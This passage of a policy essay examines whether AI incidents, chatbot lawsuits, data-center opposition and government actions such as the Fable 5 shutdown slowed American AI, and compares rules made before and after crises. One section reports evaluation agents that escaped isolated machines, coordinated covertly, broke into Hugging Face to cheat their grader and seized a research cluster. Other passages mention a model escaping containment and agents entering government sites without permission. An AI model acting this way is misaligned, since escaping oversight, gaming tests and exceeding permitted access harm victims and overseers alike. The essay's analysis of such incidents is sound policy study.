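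The companies also helped to write the rules. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have tried to shape state bills to exempt some of their main products. OpenAI said that SB 1119 "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools". Their involvement made the laws cheaper to comply with and possibly weaker than the parents wanted.

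The laws put the United States at little disadvantage in its competition with China. They apply to any company that offers chatbots to Americans, including Chinese firms such as MiniMax, whose companion app Talkie has many American users. China's internet regulator has also proposed rules for human-like AI companions.

A larger disaster might not produce such a narrow response. American law already treats children as a separate group, so legislators could protect them without restricting adults, and companies could give up some teenage users without losing much business. Protecting children is also unusually popular. When President Trump asked Congress in December 2025 for *preemption*, a federal override of state AI laws, he exempted state laws on child safety. If an AI model helped someone attack the power grid, legislators could not solve the problem by restricting one age group. They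 would be more likely to limit who may use the strongest models, or to block their release.

The chatbot cases also suggest how quickly that could happen. Regulators and senators acted within weeks of the Raine suit, but they began with questions and hearings, and the first state laws took between six months and a year. Legislators would probably move faster after an event that killed many people at once, because the evidence in the chatbot cases came out a few families at a time. They would also have more help than in 2024, because nine states are already suing OpenAI and their attorneys general have shown that they will add new incidents to old complaints. These attorneys general would be ready to use an AI disaster in their cases, much as the coal and oil industries were ready to use Chernobyl against nuclear power.

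## Have AI incidents or public opposition slowed American AI so far?

In *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a June 2022 post on the discussion site LessWrong, lc (2022) argued that Three Mile Island was a better guide than COVID-19 to how the public would react to an AI disaster. The post answered a view attributed to the writer David Chapman, that governments would forget an AI disaster as easily as they had lost interest in preventing pandemics after COVID-19 killed millions of people. A pandemic looks like a natural event, lc argued, but an accident at an AI company would give the public a culprit. If journalists could pin millions of deaths on one company, lc expected "a near shutdown of AI research".

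Commenters on the post raised several objections. One, burmesetheater, pointed out that COVID-19 may have come from a laboratory, but that the story was too complicated to turn people against virus research. The cause of an AI disaster could be just as unclear. Another, Bucky, expected strong rules after a large AI disaster but not after a small one, and thought small ones more likely. Rob Bensinger thought it equally plausible that a warning shot would slow AI or speed it up.

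Trevor Klee made a bolder forecast in an essay for a prize on predicting AGI. Klee thought one heavily publicized mishap, possibly one that killed nobody, would lead to protests and regulation that delayed AGI by decades. Klee estimated that this would cut the chance of AGI by 2043 to 2 percent, from the prize sponsor's estimate of 20 percent.

So Klee expected severe restrictions after an alarming incident without deaths, and Bucky expected few. Such an incident happened in July 2026.

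### The break-in at Hugging Face

To measure how well several of its models could hack, OpenAI gave AI agents very difficult exercises on isolated computers, without many of the safeguards in its public products. The agents found a way onto the internet, exchanged discoveries on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were mainly trying to cheat by finding the answers online. The grading program checked only for the right answers, which most of the agents already had, so the attack earned them no extra points. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the program to check for more.

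The agents obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and later took control of a research cluster at OpenAI. Some agents that read the message board refused to join in. An OpenAI team had noticed unauthorized messages and internet use in late May, but the leaders who handled a security problem in early July did not understand what was happening. OpenAI's alarms detected the agents on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed an intrusion. OpenAI admitted its involvement on July 21 and later called the incident a "warning shot".

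Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases since April in which its models had gained access to other companies' systems, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). An outside vendor had mistakenly given the models internet access.

Earlier incidents had done more harm and attracted less attention. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an August 2026 essay, describes an attacker who used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers were using its software to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in several successful attacks. Congress responded with a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing.

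The essay suggests that the July break-in alarmed politicians partly because OpenAI itself stressed that it mattered, whereas little-known security firms had uncovered the Mexican case. The victims in that case were also not in the United States. If an incident gets attention only when the company responsible admits to it, the argument about disasters is weaker than it looks. A company that had caused a serious disaster would have good reason to play it down, as Cruise did after one of its cars injured a pedestrian, although mass deaths would be much harder to hide.

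### OpenAI slowed itself down

Most of the delay after the break-in came from OpenAI's own decisions. It first stopped its most advanced models from running code or using online tools in its research clusters, then let experiments resume one at a time. On August 18, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the newest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI also began to monitor its agents much more widely, which adds about 20 percent to the computing power the monitored work uses.

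The break-in was one of OpenAI's two reasons for the pause. Early tests had also suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to meet the company's threshold for "critical" danger. OpenAI might have slowed down for that reason alone.

On September 20 another research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the switch meant to halt the model had failed. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to a different problem, agents that had entered government websites without permission. OpenAI had disclosed both problems at about the same time.

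During that pause OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported on September 28 that the model had become more persistent in completing its tasks, and that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later.

The two pauses lasted 25 days in total and applied to one company. Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Google released its fourth model in seven weeks on November 18, by the count of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. With three American companies at the frontier, a pause at one does little to reduce the country's lead in the best models. Waymo likewise kept its robotaxis running while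 Cruise's were off the road.

OpenAI's new safeguards could delay it more than its pauses, because they will apply to every future model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to document a frontier training run's safety before continuing it. If every American company did this and no Chinese company did, the American lead would shrink a little with each new model, even if no law required the extra work.

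Some of the pressure to slow down came from inside the industry. By early August, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the federal government to help build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped the industry would slow down, according to Kahn (2026), *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. At a staff meeting, Sam Altman discussed OpenAI and rival companies voluntarily pausing together, according to Siddiqui (2026), *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

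The insiders' stated reason was the danger of the models themselves, not the pressure from frightened voters that CNAS predicts. The companies may also have hoped to head off new laws and lawsuits, but outsiders can't tell how much that mattered.

### Politicians sent letters and wrote bills

The break-in did draw policymakers' attention in Washington and the states, at least for a while. On August 3, less than two weeks after OpenAI's admission, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee called Altman in for a briefing. The same day, fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the incident.

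Two of the bills that followed were narrow. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to be able to slow or shut down their most advanced models in an emergency. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report security breaches and dangerous capabilities to the Commerce Department within seven days, much as CNAS had proposed in 2025. A broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set national standards for transparency and audits. None of the three would limit how capable a model may become, and none had become law when Lieu's office published its article.

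California sued OpenAI on November 16, claiming that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). A court could eventually order OpenAI to change how it tests models, but the suit is so recent that it probably hasn't delayed anything yet. The June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's models came before the break-in, so it cannot have been a reaction to it.

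The lack of a federal law by December is weak evidence that none will come, because four and a half months is a short time for legislation. Even the first state chatbot laws took longer.

### Customers and investors stayed

Opinion polls show little sign that the break-in affected public views of AI. Quinnipiac's results on AI in daily life hardly changed between March and September. But few people use Hugging Face, and a question about daily life could easily miss a new fear that companies were losing control of their models. Polls six months apart could also miss a scare that came and went in August.

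Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of the jobs site Indeed, reported being asked about AI by more people in the past week than in the previous ten years in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, published in late September (Hyams, 2026). That week followed reports of more AI break-ins and an Anthropic researcher's public resignation. However, Hyams sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI rules, and people who know that are likely to bring their worries to Hyams.

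Demand for AI stayed strong. In September OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much of its computing power. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. Its quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from about 144 percent to 47 percent. Wary customers could explain the slowdown, but a shortage of computing power or the company's size would explain it equally well.

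Investors did not pull back either. The largest technology companies were on course to spend more than $800 billion on data centers and AI in 2026, according to Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (October 2026). Heatmap also found that some planned data centers were in serious trouble, for reasons that had little to do with rogue agents.

### Data centers have met the costliest opposition

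People who live near proposed data centers object to the facilities' use of electricity, water and land, and to the higher utility bills they expect to pay. Several organizations track the projects this opposition has stopped, but they count them differently.

Data Center Watch, a research project of the company 10a Labs, adds up the value of data center projects that local opposition has "blocked or delayed". Its *Q2 2025 UPDATE* gives $98 billion for that quarter, and its *Q1 2026* gives about $130 billion. The total fell in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), but the affected projects still made up more than half of the large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter.

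Relae, a climate company, counts only projects that community opposition has stopped. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Relae found 16 in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the investment halted in that quarter at $64 billion, probably from the same data. Heatmap searches regulatory filings and local news, questions public officials, and counts projects that developers canceled after sustained opposition.

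| Tracker | Period | What it counts | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2025 | Blocked or delayed | Not given | $98 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap | July–September 2026 | Canceled | Not given | $130 billion |

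The trackers' totals depend heavily on their definitions. Data Center Watch counts postponed and abandoned projects together, but the headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion* described them all as "successfully blocked". Heatmap's third-quarter figure is twice McLaren's, although both cover projects that stopped. Heatmap thinks its figure is still too low because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment.

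Heatmap's total for canceled projects in the first nine months of 2026 is at least $260 billion. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* counts 3,146 American projects, worth about $3 trillion, that developers plan to start between 2026 and 2030. The cancellations equal about 9 percent of that value. This is a better comparison than the $800 billion that technology companies were spending, because the canceled projects' costs would have been spread over several years. If developers replaced none of the canceled projects, they would lose roughly five months of a five-year building program.

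That estimate could be too low or too high. It could be too low because many of the 3,146 projects will never open, so opposition may have stopped a larger share of those that otherwise would have. It could be too high because developers often propose more sites than they need, a company that loses one town's vote can try another town, and some canceled projects would have failed without protests. In February the research firm Sightline Climate expected 30 to 50 percent of the 140 data centers due to open in 2026 to be late or never finished. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists community opposition among the causes, along with shortages of power and grid equipment.

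Losing five months of construction would not put American models five months behind, because companies short of computing power can keep training their best models and serve fewer customers, as OpenAI did when it closed Pro to new subscribers. A shortage would therefore slow the adoption of AI first, and would hold back the best models only if it became severe. But cancellations are speeding up. At the third quarter's pace, opponents would stop another $520 billion of projects within a year.

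All of this happened without a disaster. Data Center Watch counted 188 groups opposing data centers in mid-2025, 396 at the end of that year, and 833 at the end of March 2026 (Fortune, 2026, reported the last two counts). By the end of June there were 843, so nearly all of the growth came before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is the slow backlash that McGuire predicted, though the protesters complain mostly about power and water, and many of their complaints would apply to any large industrial building.

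### From town councils to statehouses

Governments have also begun to delay data centers. State legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centers in the first six weeks of 2026 and proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states. Maine came within one House vote of adopting the country's first. New York has since launched a statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, the very large ones that AI companies favor, and Cleveland has paused new standalone data centers. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) notes that some governments now restrict data centers before anyone has proposed one.

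A moratorium is a more serious obstacle than a lost vote in one town because it blocks every site in the area at once. Heatmap's $260 billion figure leaves out some projects that state moratoriums have stalled.

The midterm elections of November 2026 brought more opponents of data centers into office. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and candidates who had campaigned against data centers won statewide races even in Republican areas. Gina Hinojosa was elected governor of Texas, one of the industry's most important states, after promising a complete pause on new data centers, and shares in AI and data center companies fell. The data company Cleanview estimated that the pause could affect up to 88.4 gigawatts of planned capacity. That is more than five times the 16 gigawatts that developers meant to complete nationwide in 2026, so much of it would probably never be built even without a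 pause.

Heatmap's *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) concludes that the data center issue probably flipped few votes. Democrats used it heavily in attack ads. The Tech Oversight Project, a group run by former Democratic staff members, found paid messages about holding technology companies accountable in 136 federal and gubernatorial races. But Democrats were winning nearly everywhere, so it is hard to separate the ads' effect from voters' other reasons. The AI newsletter Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), also judged that AI decided little outside some local races and ballot measures.

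Politicians can act on an issue that decided few votes. Hinojosa promised a pause, and Texans who voted for other reasons will get one if the new governor keeps the promise. According to Transformer, strong federal AI legislation had become much more likely, although President Trump would still have to sign it.

### Can an incident without deaths test the argument?

The break-in is evidence against Klee's forecast. It was a widely reported mishap with an obvious culprit, yet AI companies faced only modest new obstacles in the following months, and OpenAI imposed the main ones on itself. Bucky's expectation that small incidents would bring few rules has held up better so far. lc's forecast remains untested because it was about millions of deaths, and CNAS's is also untested.

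The number of deaths is probably the wrong test, however. Three Mile Island killed nobody either, but it did lasting damage. For several days people near Harrisburg did not know whether to leave their homes, and people living near other reactors could imagine the same happening to them. The public learned of the Hugging Face break-in after the worst was over, and most people had never heard of the company. An AI accident could frighten the country without killing anyone if, for example, banks or hospitals lost the use of their computers for a week and nobody could promise that the AI responsible had stopped.

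Warning shots also change the odds of a later disaster. OpenAI calculated that if its current monitoring had covered those tests, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. If other companies adopt similar monitoring, a serious accident becomes less likely, and a few years without one would be partly due to the alarm in July 2026. That alarm could also fade. Leosha Trushin, another commenter on the 2022 post, suggested that a first AI disaster might lead people to assume that later ones could be no worse.

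## Are rules written before a disaster better than rules written after it?

*Proactive regulation* means rules that a government adopts before a disaster, based on expected risks. People who fear a domestic AI disaster usually recommend it because they expect frightened legislators to write bad rules. Experience in other industries only partly supports this view, since some laws passed after disasters have worked reasonably well. But in June 2026 the US government took emergency action against two AI models without any settled procedure, and both safety advocates and opponents of regulation objected to how it did so.

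### The case for acting early

Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, from October 2024, urged governments to act within 18 months. It warned that delay could lead to "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that slowed progress without preventing harm. Models were improving fast, with the best score on a standard set of real programming problems rising from 2 percent to 49 percent in a year. British government testers had found that some models answered biology and chemistry questions as well as people with PhDs.

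The proposal extended Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy to the whole industry. Under that policy, the company tests new models for dangerous abilities, and a model that crosses a set threshold needs stronger security and safeguards. Models below the threshold face no further delay, which limits the burden. Anthropic wanted a law requiring every leading developer to publish such a policy and its test results, and giving companies a reason to make their policies effective. It also wanted the rules to be narrow because it feared that burdensome ones would discredit the effort to prevent catastrophes. It preferred a federal law but would accept state laws as a backstop. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since a law modeled on its own practice would cost it less than it would cost rivals with no such policy.

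The 18 months ran out at the end of April 2026 without a federal law.

Egan, Michaels and Withers made a more cautious case in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a CNAS paper from November 2025. They conceded that AI changes faster than governments usually make policy, and that most early rules would rest on projections instead of evidence. They still thought waiting was dangerous, because safeguards take time to build and a catastrophe could set off a backlash in the meantime. They wanted the government to develop three capacities that would let it write good rules quickly. *Situational awareness* means knowing what the newest models can do, which would take a better-funded CAISI and legal protection for whistleblowers. *Policy agility* means being able to change rules fast. *Incident response* would come from exercises with AI companies, updated emergency playbooks and a review after each incident.

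Officials would also prepare contingency plans for particular risks, so that in an emergency they could follow a plan made calmly in advance. One plan would set out how to make testing and information sharing mandatory if voluntary arrangements failed. Egan and colleagues expected this to keep a single setback from causing a panic "that could set American AI back years". Anthropic wanted rules in force before a disaster, while CNAS mostly wanted them drafted and held in reserve.

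### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to everyone. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for cyber defense. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable do some cybersecurity work that its safeguards should have blocked. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to the White House.

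At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from both models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

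The two sides disagree about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior official told Politico that the government had begged the company for hours before turning to export controls, according to IAPP. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, an earlier model from China's Moonshot AI, could find the same software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions. If Anthropic's tests were right, the order took a leading American model off the market for something a Chinese model could already do.

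The government never published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that the order most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the Commerce Department send a company a private letter requiring a license for certain exports, effective immediately and without public notice or comment. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The export rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so the order could apply to Anthropic's own foreign staff.

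Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal basis plausible but uncertain for the government's first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. When people use a model over the internet, its *weights*, the numbers that make it work, stay on the company's servers, so it is unclear whether anything has been exported. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not go that far.

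The government let a group of American organizations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned the next day. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The two sides negotiated these terms in private, so other companies learned little about how to avoid the same treatment. Anthropic trained a new filter that stops the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests.

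The shutdown did little damage to the American lead in the best models. Anthropic's older models kept working, and competing American models stayed available. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, so the effect went beyond one company. But the shutdown lasted 18 days, a small part of a lead of six to eight months.

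American AI probably lost more ground abroad. The European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country that depends on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight". One week before the order, a presidential memorandum had stated that no company should be able to disable an AI system on which American forces depend. The order then made Anthropic do much the same to US allies. CNAS had predicted that a disaster would discredit American AI abroad, and the order did some of that damage even though no disaster had occurred.

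Safety advocates and opponents of regulation made similar complaints. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI rules, wants the government to be able to block dangerous models in extraordinary situations. But he thought that acting without clear rules put America's lead at risk, according to MacKenzie in *Trump Admin Blocks Anthropic's Latest AI Model*. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing system, because the government had acted after the model's release and without an agreed threshold of danger.

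Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who both oppose most AI regulation, predicted that companies would "slow-walk new models" for fear of similar orders. The R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* quotes their warning about a "Sword of Damocles" over every laboratory. In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) objected that companies could not have known the rule in advance and that the government had not applied it to competing models with similar abilities. Frazier wanted Congress to pass a framework for AI, so even opponents of regulation can want a statute if the alternative is unlimited discretion.

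The episode is an imperfect test of what would happen after a disaster, because no one had been hurt and the public had not demanded action. The government was already fighting Anthropic over military uses of its models. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labeled the company a risk to its supply chain, and after the June order Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated having "kicked" Anthropic out. If officials mainly wanted to punish Anthropic, better emergency planning would not have stopped them, though a statute could have given the company a clearer standard to enforce in court.

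The FAA grounded the DC-10 in 1979 for twice as long as the Fable shutdown lasted, even though the agency used existing powers and treated every airline with that plane alike. Established rules may not shorten a crisis, but other companies can learn from them what to expect and what they must fix.

### Laws passed after other crises

The drug amendments of 1962 are a well-known example of a law passed after a disaster. Thalidomide, a sedative sold widely in Europe from 1957, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. Few American children were harmed because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve the drug. After the Washington Post told Kelsey's story in July 1962, Congress passed the amendments unanimously, and President Kennedy signed them in October.

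The new law did not fit the disaster very well. Companies already had to show that a drug was safe, and the law mainly added a requirement to prove that it worked. Thalidomide worked as a sedative but was unsafe. Much of the text came from a bill by Senator Estes Kefauver, whose hearings since 1959 had concentrated on high drug prices. The bill had been struggling until the scandal revived it.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman calculated that the number of new drugs reaching Americans had fallen from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 after it, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. Other economists thought the law explained only part of the fall. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had no such requirement at the time. They found that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the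 United States and threefold in Britain during the 1960s.

The 1962 law also had large benefits that appeared later. The FDA reviewed some 3,400 drugs it had approved for safety alone between 1938 and 1962, and found that more than 1,000 had not been shown to work. Other countries adopted similar standards. American companies went on to develop more new drugs than those of any other country, helped by high domestic prices and public research money. The law probably delayed some useful medicines for years, but it didn't end American leadership in drug development.

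Sarbanes-Oxley, the 2002 law on company accounts, followed the same pattern more quickly. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts, and the telephone company WorldCom admitted a huge accounting fraud in June 2002. President Bush signed the law on July 30. The legal scholar Roberta Romano (2005) called it "quack corporate governance", arguing that Congress had adopted proposals that had circulated for years despite research suggesting they would not work. Regulators had expected the law's rule on internal financial controls to cost an average company about $91,000 a year. In a survey of large companies, the average first-year cost was more than $4 million.

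Later evidence was more favorable to the law. John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan (2014) reviewed more than 120 studies and found that costs had fallen over time and that financial reporting had probably improved. They could not determine whether the benefits exceeded the costs. Joseph Piotroski and Srinivasan (2008) studied where foreign companies chose to list their shares, the closest equivalent to American leadership in this case. Large companies were no less likely to choose New York after the law, but some small ones turned to London. In 2010, Congress permanently exempted small companies from the costliest audit requirement.

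These studies show whether each law did good or harm, but not whether legislators would have written a better one in calmer times. Few comparable laws exist from both calm periods and the aftermath of disasters, so nobody has measured that difference well. *Policy Shock* (2017), a collection edited by Edward Balleisen and colleagues, compares how governments responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. The responses varied too much for the editors to identify a general tendency to overreact.

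Both laws show that hurried legislators reach for existing proposals. This supports CNAS's contingency plans more than it supports the view that every law passed in a crisis is bad. People who want harsher measures could benefit too. Legislators in several states have already drafted moratoriums on data centers, and after a disaster those bills would be as ready to use as anything CNAS had prepared.

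### Writing rules without knowing the harm

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that governments can control a new technology fairly easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms and users depend on it, and control has become slow and expensive. This problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, implies that rules written before a disaster are easier to impose but less well informed than rules written after it.

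Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 is an extreme example of rules written too early. It limited self-propelled vehicles to four miles per hour in the country and two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament wrote it for heavy steam engines that damaged roads and frightened horses. Some of the restrictions were still in force when the first gasoline cars arrived, and Parliament did not lift them until 1896. A milder example is the European Commission's first draft of its AI law, in 2021, which sorted AI systems by their intended use. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, so legislators had to add them later.

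American rules written in advance might also have failed. A law requiring companies to test models for dangerous abilities before release would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents escaped during that kind of test.

Governments also seldom go back to correct old rules. In 2020 the US Department of Health and Human Services found that it had never edited 85 percent of its regulations from before 1990. It seems unlikely that nearly all of these rules still work well.

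Genetic engineering is the best counterexample. In 1974 biologists called for a voluntary pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different species, because they feared creating dangerous organisms. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued safety guidelines in 1976, before anyone had been harmed, and began to relax them within about three years, as experiments did not produce the feared results. Cambridge, Massachusetts, also halted the riskier experiments in 1976 and passed an ordinance the following year. It later became one of the world's main centers of biotechnology, and the United States kept its lead in the field despite the early rules.

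The NIH could relax the guidelines easily because they were conditions on research grants, and it could rewrite them without asking Congress. Collingridge similarly recommended that governments prefer decisions they can easily reverse. By that standard, Anthropic was right in 2024 to ask for flexible tests, and an early AI law should either expire unless Congress renews it or let an agency update the thresholds.

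Even good early rules may not prevent a panic. The federal government had licensed every commercial reactor from the start, yet Three Mile Island still turned people against nuclear power. When the Commerce Department acted against Fable, California's law on frontier models had been in force for more than five months, and Anthropic had been working with government testers for nearly two years. Neither the state law nor the testing gave federal officials a way to restrict a model, so they used a law written for other purposes.

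### The rules adopted so far

Three states have passed laws on frontier models, not counting narrower laws on chatbots. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Companies must report within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois will require annual audits by independent firms, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (from the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

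The federal government has so far relied on voluntary arrangements. The table compares the main ones with the state laws and the proposals Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in November 2026.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirements | Power to block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | No |
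| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Published safety framework, faster incident reports | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027, audits from 2028 | Similar to the above, plus annual independent audits | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | Signed June 2, 2026 | Voluntary government testing before release | No |
| White House accord | Signed September 29, 2026 | Voluntary internal controls, outside auditor, board committee | No |
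| Amodei's November plan | Proposed | Mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, evaluators inside companies | Yes, including risky training |

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), came ten days before the Fable shutdown. It invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability.

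By its own terms, the order's section on frontier models also cannot be used to create a mandatory license. But it does not limit agencies' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department required a license for Fable under export-control law soon afterward.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that major developers can decline to take part. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) expects the opposite problem, that the voluntary steps could become requirements in practice. Companies can't easily prepare for either outcome. The White House finished the detailed framework by its August 1 deadline but would not disclose it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). It had still not published the framework as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models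 remains hidden*.

The September accord is even looser. Trump signed it with the heads or senior executives of companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, and called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the accord leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law.

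The Atlantic Council proposes rules for emergencies instead. The government would publish its criteria for restricting a model, and CAISI would have to make a written finding before the Commerce Department could act. For a widely used model, the finding would have to show broad, continuing harm and reach Congress within 48 hours. Emergency orders would lapse after 30 days unless officials produced new evidence. The Fable shutdown ended sooner than that, so the time limit would not have shortened it, but the required finding might have prevented it. These rules would require few resources and would matter most in the weeks after a disaster. The Atlantic Council also acknowledges that companies may share less with CAISI if what they share can get a model banned.

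Anthropic's position has moved well beyond its 2024 proposal. In June 2026 Amodei argued that publishing safety information was no longer enough and that frontier models should have to pass technical tests, as airliners do. Under Anthropic's plan, developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator, according to The Decoder. A rating and assignment system would match developers with evaluators to stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. OpenAI's plan, published eight days earlier, would not let evaluators block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The institute adds that most of what OpenAI's plan would need, including agreed thresholds and qualified assessors, does not exist yet.

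The comparison with aviation overstates how developed AI testing is, because AI testing doesn't have decades of crash investigations to draw on. Anthropic itself described the science of evaluating AI risks as "nascent" in 2024. An agency with the power to block models but no reliable tests might approve dangerous models or hold back safe ones.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) went further and proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause, and companies could keep working on the next model by other means during the wait. A company that produced two such models in a year and made no progress while it waited would lose four to six months, which is most of the American lead. The real loss would be smaller and would depend on how much of the work on new models AI had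 taken over by then. Existing early rules place little burden on companies because they mainly require them to publish, report and submit to audits. Rules strong enough to prevent a disaster could be much more burdensome.

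## Would China's political system protect its AI industry from a backlash?

Restrictions after an American AI disaster would end the US lead only if China's AI industry kept advancing. The Chinese Communist Party faces no competitive elections, censors the press and has made AI a national priority, so it may be able to ignore some accidents that would lead to restrictions in the United States. But Chinese officials have halted railway projects, reactors, robotaxi permits and video games, in one case after an incident that injured nobody. Most of these halts ended within two years.

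### The case that China is insulated

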